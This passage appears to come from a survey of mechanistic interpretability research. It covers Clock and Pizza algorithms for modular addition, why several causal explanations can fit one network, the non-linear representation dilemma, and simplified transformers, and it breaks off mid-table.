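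With an odd modulus such as 59, no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. Using several circles helps because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another. Model A also had a second set of circles, on which the nearly opposite pairs from the first set were close together. This second set contributed little to the final predictions and gave only 16.7% accuracy on its own.

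Trained networks don't use exactly the four absolute values in this example. One MLP that Zhong and colleagues analysed weight by weight used 44 neurons for a single circle, but the extra factor still appeared. They proved that it appears in any symmetric linear combination of the sines and cosines of the two inputs, so they identified a Pizza by this factor rather than by the exact circuit.

### Telling the two apart

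Zhong and colleagues designed two measures to separate the algorithms. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. It is the average cosine similarity between

$$\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}$$

where $Q_{abc}$ is the logit for answer $c$. A pure Pizza uses only $E_a+E_b$, so the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. In a Clock the effect of changing $E_a$ depends on $E_b$, so they generally differ.

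*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the typical spread of these logits among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, divided by their spread over all pairs, so it is 0 if $a-b$ fully determines the logit. Another test, circle isolation, removes everything from the embeddings except one or a few circles.

| Test | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
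|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With one circle, Model A's accuracy was 32.8%, and it fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. For each of Model A's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99.2–99.3% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. So a formula can explain most of the variance and still miss the dependence on $a-b$ that distinguishes the two algorithms.

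Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found a fairly sharp transition from mostly Pizzas when attention was nearly constant to mostly Clocks when it was nearly ordinary. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to become Clocks. In one network with fully ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. Some networks fitted neither description, and their embeddings lay on lines or more complicated curves.

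The measures are harder to interpret outside the networks they were made for. Zhong and Andreas applied them to their modular addition networks with frozen random cores and got 0.88 on both, which they called consistent with a Clock-like solution. The distance irrelevance is close to Model B's, but the gradient symmetricity is much closer to Model A's. The Clock-like label has some support, because the gradient symmetricity falls below the 98% cut-off that Zhong and colleagues used for Pizzas when sorting their runs. But that cut-off came from one-layer networks adding modulo 59, and the random-core networks had two layers and added modulo 199. They may be using some third method.

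### A shared scheme

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary MLPs all follow a single, more abstract procedure. It compares this procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation modulo a composite number into calculations modulo smaller numbers. In the earlier example, 8 + 6 modulo 12, the sum leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. The sum also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

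Such a list is called a coset. A prime like 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets. But a neuron tuned to one frequency is active on numbers that lie near each other on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group of numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way, and the right answer gets the highest total across all frequencies.

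They prove that a network needs few frequencies. If it adds up plain waves $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ at $m$ randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For $n=59$, five frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.5 with 90% probability. The number required grows with the logarithm of $n$, and in experiments the number of learned frequencies grew in the same way for all three kinds of network. The theorem leaves out the Pizza's extra factor, however, so it does not directly cover a network that has one.

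The other main evidence concerns individual neurons. In the first MLP layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to

$$\cos(wa+\phi_a) + \cos(wb+\phi_b)$$

where $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ are phases, which shift the two waves. McCracken and colleagues call this a simple neuron. In MLPs of up to four layers, they could replace every neuron's input with fitted waves of this kind and keep perfect accuracy. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in $a+b$. This may seem to contradict Nanda and colleagues, who fitted most neurons with products of waves. But they fitted activations after the ReLU, and a ReLU applied to a sum of waves produces products.

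McCracken and colleagues treat an abstract algorithm as a template that can have many implementations. By that standard, Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. But the standard is loose, because any network that scores answers by adding up a few well-chosen waves would probably meet it, whether or not the network fails on opposite points.

### Disc or torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the networks called Clocks and Pizzas also have the same internal geometry. They examined one of each from the models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In each network they grouped the MLP neurons by frequency and recorded the inputs to one group for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Plotted with one point per pair, these inputs formed a disc in both networks, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. A Pizza should produce a disc, but a Clock that had already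 multiplied in its attention layer should have produced a circle.

Two MLPs without attention served as comparisons. One added the two embeddings and also produced a disc. The other concatenated them into one longer vector. Its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and needed four dimensions, each explaining about 25% of the variance.

The torus keeps the position of $a$ on one circle and the position of $b$ on another:

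$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb)$$

Adding the first number to the third and the second to the fourth maps the torus onto the disc. This loses information. On the clock face, for example, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are different points on the torus, but both map to the centre of the disc.

A theorem in the same paper connects this geometry to the phases of simple neurons. If a neuron's two phases are equal, its input is

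$$\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi) = \cos\phi\,(\cos wa+\cos wb) - \sin\phi\,(\sin wa+\sin wb)$$

Every neuron in the group then receives a mixture of the same two numbers, which are the coordinates of a point on the disc. If the phases differ, the mixture generally involves all four coordinates of the torus. The theorem has three main conditions:

- All neurons in the group are simple neurons with the same frequency.
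- The phases for $a$ and $b$ follow the same distribution.
- The phases vary over a continuous range, not just a few values.

The first condition excludes the Clock at this layer, because $\cos w(a+b)$ is not a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether trained networks meet the conditions. The distinction between disc and torus is also less clear in practice than in the theorem, because nearly equal phases produce a torus so flat that it is hard to tell from a disc.

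To check the phases, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of the four designs and found the pair of numbers that activated each neuron most. Equal phases put this pair on the diagonal, where $a=b$. The pairs were on the diagonal in the adding MLP, mostly near it in both transformers, and spread widely in the concatenating MLP. On a statistical measure of the distance between these distributions, the two transformer designs were 0.034 apart, and each was 0.17–0.20 from the concatenating MLP. A separate analysis counted the holes in each shape (a disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and a hollow interior). It gave the same grouping in the first layer, but circles became common in later layers.

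The format of the input therefore largely determines the geometry. When a network adds embeddings from a single table before any other step, each neuron applies the same weights to $a$ and $b$, so its phases must be equal. Concatenation gives each input its own weights. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that concatenating the embeddings sharply changed the behaviour of one-layer MLPs and led to very high distance irrelevance. Using a separate table for each input but still adding the embeddings made little difference.

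Some evidence still distinguishes the two transformers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention also received a wave in $a+b$, so attention does some multiplication before the MLP. They recomputed the two older measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, over all combinations of inputs and answers. Neither always separated constant from ordinary attention, but the statistical distance between the two designs was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They describe the designs as very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with a distance of 0.78. Their 703 networks also used different training settings from the originals, although the two downloaded models used the original settings.

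Both sets of results could be correct. The disc describes activations on real inputs, while gradient symmetricity measures what happens when an embedding moves in any direction, including to points that don't represent any number. In a network with ordinary attention, moving an embedding can also change the attention weights. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) report Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both designs and Clock-like products in later layers and in the logits. If so, the two names partly describe different stages of one computation.

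### Why circles appear

If networks with different designs learn the same waves, the task or the training must favour those waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive the waves from the training data. For a fixed $a$, the addition table matches each $b$ with an answer shifted by $a$. All such shifts have the same eigenvectors, which are waves. So when the weights are small, the training equations split into nearly independent ones, one for each frequency.

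Frequencies then compete within each neuron. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a frequency tends to dominate if it starts out strong and its input and output phases are already nearly aligned. In that paper's network, both inputs share the same weights, and the output phase ends up at twice the input phase. Wang and colleagues give each input its own weights, and the output phase approaches the sum of the two input phases. The rule is the same in both networks, because shared weights make the two input phases equal. The alignment can therefore arise whether the design leads to a disc or allows a torus.

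*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained on the task does not always end up with a single frequency. The analysis by He and colleagues assumes small initial weights and a quadratic activation function, though they saw the same pattern in experiments with ReLU networks of 512 neurons.

Researchers disagree about the order of events. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Beyond Neural Collapse* that the output weights form a circle first. The training signal that reaches the embeddings then lies in the plane of that circle, and weight decay shrinks the parts of the embeddings outside that plane. Their theory assumes that the output weights already lie in a plane, so it describes a network with one circle. McCracken and colleagues rarely found such networks.

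In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) measured how much a network's predictions violate rules such as $a+b=b+a$. In 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once the violations fell below a certain level, and the embeddings usually became visibly circular only later. Nanda and colleagues had found that their circuit formed well before test accuracy rose. The two findings may be compatible, because Nanda and colleagues tracked frequencies in the logits, which can become important before the embeddings look circular.

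Whether a network needs weight decay to generalise seems to depend on the data. Hwang and Park's network generalised without it when trained on 80% of all pairs. Nanda and colleagues' network, trained on 30%, needed weight decay or another form of regularisation. Wang and colleagues also trained on 80%, but gave a tenth of the training examples random answers. Without weight decay, their network memorised the whole training set and scored zero on the test. With a moderate amount, it generalised and did not learn the random answers.

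### Four standards of sameness

Even two runs of the same design usually learn different frequencies, but this is only a difference in labelling. With a prime modulus, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns one frequency into another, and McCracken and colleagues use this to compare neurons directly. Other differences matter under some standards and not others:

| Standard | Constant or ordinary attention (Models A and B) | Adding or concatenating MLP |
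|---|---|---|
| Formula for the logits | Different: only A shows the extra factor clearly | Different: the factor is weak or absent with concatenation |
| Geometry in the first layer | Same: disc | Different: disc and torus |
| Error pattern | Different: only A fails at particular values of $a-b$ when reduced to one circle | Different: only adding makes opposite points hard |
| Response to intervention | Different: gradient symmetricity of 99% and 33% | Different: high and low gradient symmetricity |

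A formula can be too strict a standard for deciding whether two networks use the same algorithm. He et al. trained a ReLU network to add modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with $|x|$, $x^2$ and $x^4$, but fell to about 4%, or chance level, with $x$ and $x^3$. The network needs only the part of the function that treats positive and negative inputs alike. But $|x|$ gives the extra factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$, while $x^2$ gives its square. If the formula defines the algorithm, switching from $|x|$ to $x^2$ changes the algorithm, even though every weight and every answer stays the same.

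Error patterns are useful even when a network makes no errors, because its second choices can reveal the method. For the squared version, He and colleagues predict particular wrong answers with raised scores. The reason is that

$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2a-c)) + \tfrac14\cos(w(2b-c))$$

The last two terms are highest at $c=2a$ and $c=2b$. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the network should rank 11 first, with 6 and 16 tied for second. A Clock that used all frequencies equally would not rank 6 and 16 above the other wrong answers. This exact ranking assumes that the network uses every frequency equally and that the neurons' phases balance out, so a network with only five frequencies would give a messier ranking.

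Whether two geometries count as the same depends on which transformations one allows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place the disc and the torus in one family because a linear map turns the torus into the disc, though no linear map does the reverse. The similarity score that Sun and Toneva used to separate sorters from counters tests for linear maps in both directions, so it would probably rate the disc and the torus as different. Sun and Toneva define two algorithms as equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other, but they add that this works only relative to a chosen level of detail. McCracken and colleagues chose a level at which only the combination of frequencies matters, while Zhong and colleagues chose one at which it matters whether the network multiplies the embeddings or averages them.

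Interventions test that last difference most directly. For example, we can add any vector $v$ to the embedding of $a$ and subtract it from the embedding of $b$. This can't change the output of a pure Pizza, which uses only the sum of the two embeddings, but it generally changes the output of a Clock, because it changes the products that the Clock uses. Gradient symmetricity is roughly this test for very small $v$. Model A nearly passes it, while Model B clearly fails. By this standard, the two original models still use different algorithms, even though real inputs produce the same disc in both.

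## Why several algorithms can fit the same network

The dispute over Clocks and Pizzas was about whether different networks use the same algorithm. A single network can also pass the standard tests for several algorithms at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of a network are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation of a behaviour meets a fixed set of standards for validity.

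An explanation here consists of an algorithm and a claim about where in the network each step takes place. Two explanations conflict if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### One swap, step by step

The strictest common standard is causal abstraction. Researchers use an alignment map $\tau$ to translate the network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, then check that both respond to changes in the same way:

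$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(A_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $N_i$ is the network after a change $i$ to its activations, $A_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding change to its variables, and Run gives all the resulting values. Changing the network and then translating its values must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

Take XOR, the task of answering 1 if exactly one of two inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1. One algorithm works out $P$ (at least one input is 1) and $Q$ (the inputs are not both 1), and answers 1 if both are true. Now take a network with two hidden neurons that answers 1 if $y$ is above 0.5:

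$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $P$ | $Q$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose $h_1$ represents $P$, where any positive value means true, and $h_2$ represents $Q$, where 0 means true. An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input but replaces an activation with its value from a source input. Let the base be (1, 1) and the source be (0, 1), and suppose we intervene on $Q$. In the algorithm, $Q$ changes from 0 to 1 while $P$ stays at 1, so the answer changes from 0 to 1. In the network, $h_2$ changes from 1 to 0 while $h_1$ stays at 2, so $y$ becomes 2 and the answer also changes to 1.

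Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. With $n$ possible inputs, base $b$ and source $s$, the IIA for $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s} \mathbf{1}\big[A_{Q\leftarrow Q(s)}(b) = N_{h_2\leftarrow h_2(s)}(b)\big]$$

All 16 pairs of inputs agree, so the IIA is 1. It is also 1 for $P$. If we had claimed that $h_2$ stands for $P$, only 6 of the 16 swaps would have agreed. So we can use IIA to reject a wrong explanation even when the network makes no mistakes.

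Swapping doesn't rule out every rival algorithm, though. We can reverse the labels, so that $h_1 = 0$ means "neither input is 1" and $h_2 = 1$ means "both inputs are 1". The algorithm then outputs 1 if neither statement is true. Every swap still gives the result this algorithm predicts, but its logic gates are different, just as the same voltage gate can be read as computing AND or OR.

A third algorithm counts the ones and checks whether the count is 1. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ together represent the count, the IIA is again 1. This is a much weaker result, because swapping both neurons replaces the whole hidden layer, so the network gives its answer for the source input.

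### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to test huge numbers of candidate explanations. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they searched it for explanations in two ways.

The researchers tested every circuit they could make by deleting neurons and connections from the network, and 85 had perfect accuracy. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, keeping only readings in which each neuron's gate was consistent with the gates feeding into it. This left an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

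The other search started with two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to assign each one's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. It found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1, including some for each algorithm.

Many of the readings differ only in where they divide a neuron's activations into 0 and 1. In one of the networks, a first-layer neuron counts as a NAND gate (not both) with a cut-off of −0.003 and as a NOR gate (neither) with a cut-off of 0.321. The neuron has different activations for zero, one and two active inputs, so a binary label has to group two of these cases.

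The totals are therefore higher than the number of substantially different algorithms. In the same network, 4 of 56 possible formulas for XOR had a perfect mapping. These four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which values they call 0 and 1. One pair uses the "at least one, but not both" method above. The other computes XOR that way and then combines the result with "at least one" again, which does not change the result. Even so, the network does not determine whether the extra step is part of its algorithm. The "at least one" step can also be mapped to either of two neurons.

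Larger networks had many more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate also had several explanations.

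Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this reduction because a network that learns more tasks should use its neurons more efficiently. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than the XOR networks. But they also have far more components, which increases the number of candidate explanations.

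Recent studies of language models still find several circuits for one behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that this should be common. A large model has so many possible subsets of connections that some subsets with little overlap must produce almost the same final vector. If the model's top answer scores clearly higher than the alternatives, those subsets also give the same prediction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that differ in structure but have the same function in the open Pythia language models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters.

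*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is a little surprising, since a wide margin should make it easier for another circuit to give the same answer. However, that argument is about subsets of connections, and this experiment tested groups of neurons.

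### Any algorithm, any network

The XOR searches used simple alignment maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complex. In their set-up, an invertible function $\phi$ rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable. To swap a variable, the researcher applies $\phi$ to the base and source activations, copies that variable's coordinates from source to base, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ to return to ordinary activations.

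If $\phi$ changes nothing, each variable corresponds to a set of neurons. If $\phi$ is a rotation, it corresponds to a set of directions. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. **The inputs are countable.** One could list them one after another, as is possible for all finite texts and for all digital images.
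2. **No layer loses information about the input.** Different inputs always produce different activations. A ReLU can violate this by turning many values into zero, but randomly initialised transformers satisfy it with probability 1.
3. **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each possible answer, some activation vector at that layer would make the network give it. A narrow final layer can put some answers out of reach, but this seems to be rare in language models.
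4. **The algorithm fits.** The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. **The network solves the task.** Otherwise it would disagree with the algorithm even without a swap.

The proof relies on the fact that a single real number can encode the whole input. Suppose an XOR network has three hidden neurons, so that $\phi$ has three coordinates, with one for $P$, one for $Q$ and one spare. Let every coordinate of $\phi$ be a number that encodes the whole input. Anyone who knows the code can then recover $P$ from the coordinate for $P$, and $Q$ from the coordinate for $Q$.

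We next swap $Q$, again with base (1, 1) and source (0, 1). The $P$ coordinate then contains the code for (1, 1) and the $Q$ coordinate the code for (0, 1). No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can still choose which activations $\phi^{-1}$ maps it to. The algorithm predicts 1, so we choose activations that make the network output 1. Repeating this for every mixture gives an IIA of 1.

The inverse map now contains the algorithm's answer to every swap. It works like the output table that made an adder multiply by storing an answer for every sum, except that the answers are stored in the researcher's map instead of the network.

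This theorem fixes the maps at both ends of the network. The input map leaves the input unchanged, and the output map picks the most probable answer. The ambiguity therefore comes entirely from how the inner states encode the algorithm's variables, not from relabelling the inputs or answers. Even knowing exactly what the tokens mean doesn't tell us what the vectors between the input and output represent.

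An unrestricted map can perform steps that the network never performs, so it is not a harmless change of basis, which the neighbouring weights can absorb without changing the steps.

The theorem only shows that such a map exists, and it assumes infinitely precise activations. A 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values, which is enough to label every input in an experiment but not every possible sentence. Sutter and colleagues therefore tested whether ordinary training could find such maps, using reversible neural networks as $\phi$.

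In the first task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and must output true if both pairs match or neither does, and false if only one does. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, it aligned well with the early layers of a trained MLP but much less well with the third. With more powerful maps, it aligned almost perfectly with every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Even in a randomly initialised MLP, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80%.

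The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to", a model should continue with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the larger ones learned the task. The non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. Those models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, and they cannot do the task, so the map must have supplied the solution.

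Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another way, but if they allow any map, even a perfect IIA is almost no evidence that the network uses the proposed algorithm.

### Putnam's rock

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes the theorem as a stronger version of an old argument about what it means for a physical object to run a program. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed, almost anything runs almost any program. For example, a program might pass through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's exact physical state differs at each of four successive moments. If we call its states at the first and third moments "A" and its states at the second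 and fourth "B", the rock has followed the program.

David Chalmers replied that an implementation needs more structure than this. A program's state usually has several components, and each should correspond to its own part of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the program specifies, including in situations that never occur. Our labels for the rock cover only what happened, so they don't meet this requirement.

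The theorem shows that an unrestricted map can pass interchange interventions, even though these seem to test what Chalmers asked for. Each variable has its own coordinates, and each swap tests a situation that would not otherwise occur. Unlike the labels on the rock, the map lets someone control the network by making it respond as the algorithm predicts. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues are willing to count such cases as implementations, but they deny that all of them provide good explanations.

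Two circuits for the matching task illustrate how several algorithms can fit the same network. The first circuit checks whether each pair of inputs matches, then compares the results. The second computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses that record. A translation can turn the second circuit into the first, because comparing the record with the final answer reveals whether the second pair matches.

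But to set "the first pair matches" to true in the first circuit, we change only one variable. In the second, we must overwrite the record and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that looks only at the second pair. The translation makes this look like a single change, even though it rewires the circuit.

### Attention patterns that explain nothing

Networks can also do the same task with very different attention patterns. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied languages of balanced brackets with limited nesting depth, in which "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model needs to identify the last unmatched opening bracket. The obvious method is to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had seen attention patterns like this.

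Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth. They proved that, under some technical conditions, a model that predicts optimally at every length must satisfy a balance condition:

$$(e_c - e_{c'})^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(e_{\text{open}} - e_{\text{close}}) = 0$$

Here $e_{\text{open}}$ and $e_{\text{close}}$ are the first-layer vectors for a matching pair, and $e_c$ and $e_{c'}$ are the vectors for any two closing brackets that might attend to the pair. The equation requires the difference in score between the two brackets in a pair to be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them. The value vectors can then make the pair's two contributions cancel.

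The proof involves inserting more and more matched pairs of brackets into a text. These pairs should not affect which bracket can close next. If each pair made even a small contribution, enough pairs would outweigh the information about the unmatched bracket.

The condition barely constrains where the model attends, and even attention spread evenly over all earlier tokens satisfies it. In "[()", for example, let the value vector for "(" be $u$ and the one for ")" be $-u$. They cancel, leaving only the vectors for "[" and the start token, from which the MLP can compute that "]" may come next. Wen and colleagues proved that a model with uniform attention can handle these languages at any length, and in their experiments such models scored above 99%. This fits the earlier finding that a transformer with a running sum instead of attention could balance parentheses.

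Ordinary training also produced a wide range of attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained 40 two-layer models from different random starts and compared their attention patterns on one sequence. The average squared difference was 2.20 with positional encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 with one version of the restricted first layer, so the variety depends heavily on the architecture.

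Single weight matrices can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues proved that removing weights from a large random transformer can make it approximate either of two quite different smaller transformers, with any one chosen matrix the same in both cases. But the theorem doesn't rule out an explanation based on the whole network, and the balance condition is a partial explanation of this kind. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that encouraged balance, the models did better on sequences about 16 times as long as those in training.

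### Limiting the map

The most common response to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the lookup table in the proof, and there is some evidence that linear maps are often enough. In a network trained on the matching task, rotating the activations was enough to reveal the algorithm that checks each pair. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained language model represents non-linearly.

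Some small recurrent networks that learn to repeat a sequence represent each symbol by a vector's direction and its position by the vector's size. A search limited to linear maps could miss this encoding, and we can't rule out that language models do something similar.

Limiting the map, for example to linear functions, prevents the extreme result that every algorithm fits, but several algorithms may still fit equally well. The tens of thousands of circuit readings in the XOR network used only cut-offs on single neurons, which are simpler than most linear maps.

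Researchers can also weigh the accuracy of a map against its complexity. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map reached a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before the model had learned anything. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect alignment only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training made the relevant variable easier to find, which is better evidence for the proposed algorithm than a high IIA alone.

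It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about probes and never settled it. Even linear maps may add something the model lacks, because their IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task.

### Testing on new inputs

A lookup table has no entries for inputs it has never seen, so new inputs are a more direct test of what the map contributes. Sutter and colleagues trained a map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on a different set, and the IIA was low. An ordinary test set is not enough to reveal this, since their other maps performed well on held-out examples that had not been chosen to contain entirely new names.

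Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation makes an implementation explanatory. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If the child checks each pair and compares the results, the same method should work with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. An explanation that works only for the original shapes and faces would not predict this. Geiger and colleagues cite similar evidence from language models, where variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task.

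They also write that Sutter and colleagues found the unrestricted maps strikingly difficult to learn. This is true only of one algorithm for the matching task, which starts by copying the first vector and stayed at an IIA of about 50% with every type of map. In the other cases, training found accurate maps even for random networks. We therefore can't rely on bad maps being hard to find, which makes the test on new inputs more important.

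This test can mislead if the network fails on the new inputs, because a low IIA may then mean that the network's algorithm is narrow rather than that the map is wrong. Researchers therefore need inputs that are new to the map but that the network can still handle.

### Living with several explanations

Some philosophers of science would not expect a network to have a single explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion using Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers could likewise accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. This seems right for the two versions of the XOR algorithm that differ only in their labels, since they predict the same result for every possible swap.

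The case for accepting several explanations of the same network is less convincing when they disagree about which components matter. Two circuits can reproduce the same answers but imply different effects from editing a neuron that belongs to only one of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in how to analyse a model and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Anyone who accepts several explanations should therefore check that they agree about the effects of the interventions relevant to their purpose.

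Additional criteria can rule out some explanations, but simplicity alone is not enough to settle on one. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than a completely different one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes that a circuit should be consistent across inputs and specific to its task. Circuits made of whole components were consistent but used largely the same MLP layers for every task, while circuits made of single neurons were specific but changed from one input to the next.

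*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network as a whole can match an algorithm perfectly under intervention without the match showing which part of the network represents which variable. Identifying those parts also requires that each variable have its own separate block of the network.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an explanation (interpretive equivalence) without choosing among the possible explanations. Their method produced the scores that separated sorters from counters. They first alter parts of one network that don't affect the behaviour in question, which gives a variant that should still run the same algorithm. They then check whether the original network's activations are closer to those of the variant or to those of the other network.

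If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variant should have no advantage, so it should be closer only about half the time. Let $s$ be the number of times the variant is closer, with two comparisons in each of $n$ rounds. The score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if the variant is closer in 10 of them, 0.5 if it is closer in 15, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

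Sun and Toneva applied this to indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Earlier circuit studies had found one method across the Pythia models and a different one in two sizes of GPT-2. The similarity scores matched those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. However, two of the Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

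The method still depends on earlier choices. Making the variants requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant to the behaviour, and Sun and Toneva took this from published circuits. If several circuits fit, a component may be irrelevant under one circuit but essential under another. Their theory also needs a limited class of alignment maps. If any map were allowed, then by the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, almost every network would implement almost every algorithm, and any two networks that solve the task would count as equivalent.

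## Stripped-down transformers whose weights can be read as an algorithm

Researchers can reduce the number of explanations that fit a network by studying transformers whose inputs are already numbers with a known meaning. If they know which slot of each vector contains an input and which contains an answer, they don't need to search for an alignment map, and they may be able to read the algorithm directly from the weights.

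Most of this work uses linear regression. The network receives several examples of an input $x$ with its answer $y$, all produced by the same rule $y = wx$, and must predict the answer for a new input, the query. The number $w$ changes from one sequence to the next, so the network has to infer it from the examples. This is a form of in-context learning, which means getting better at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the weights.

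### What researchers remove

Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, use a typical set-up. The table lists its main simplifications:

| Part of a standard transformer | Usual replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | Each vector contains the numbers themselves, such as $(x, y)$ | Every coordinate has a known meaning |
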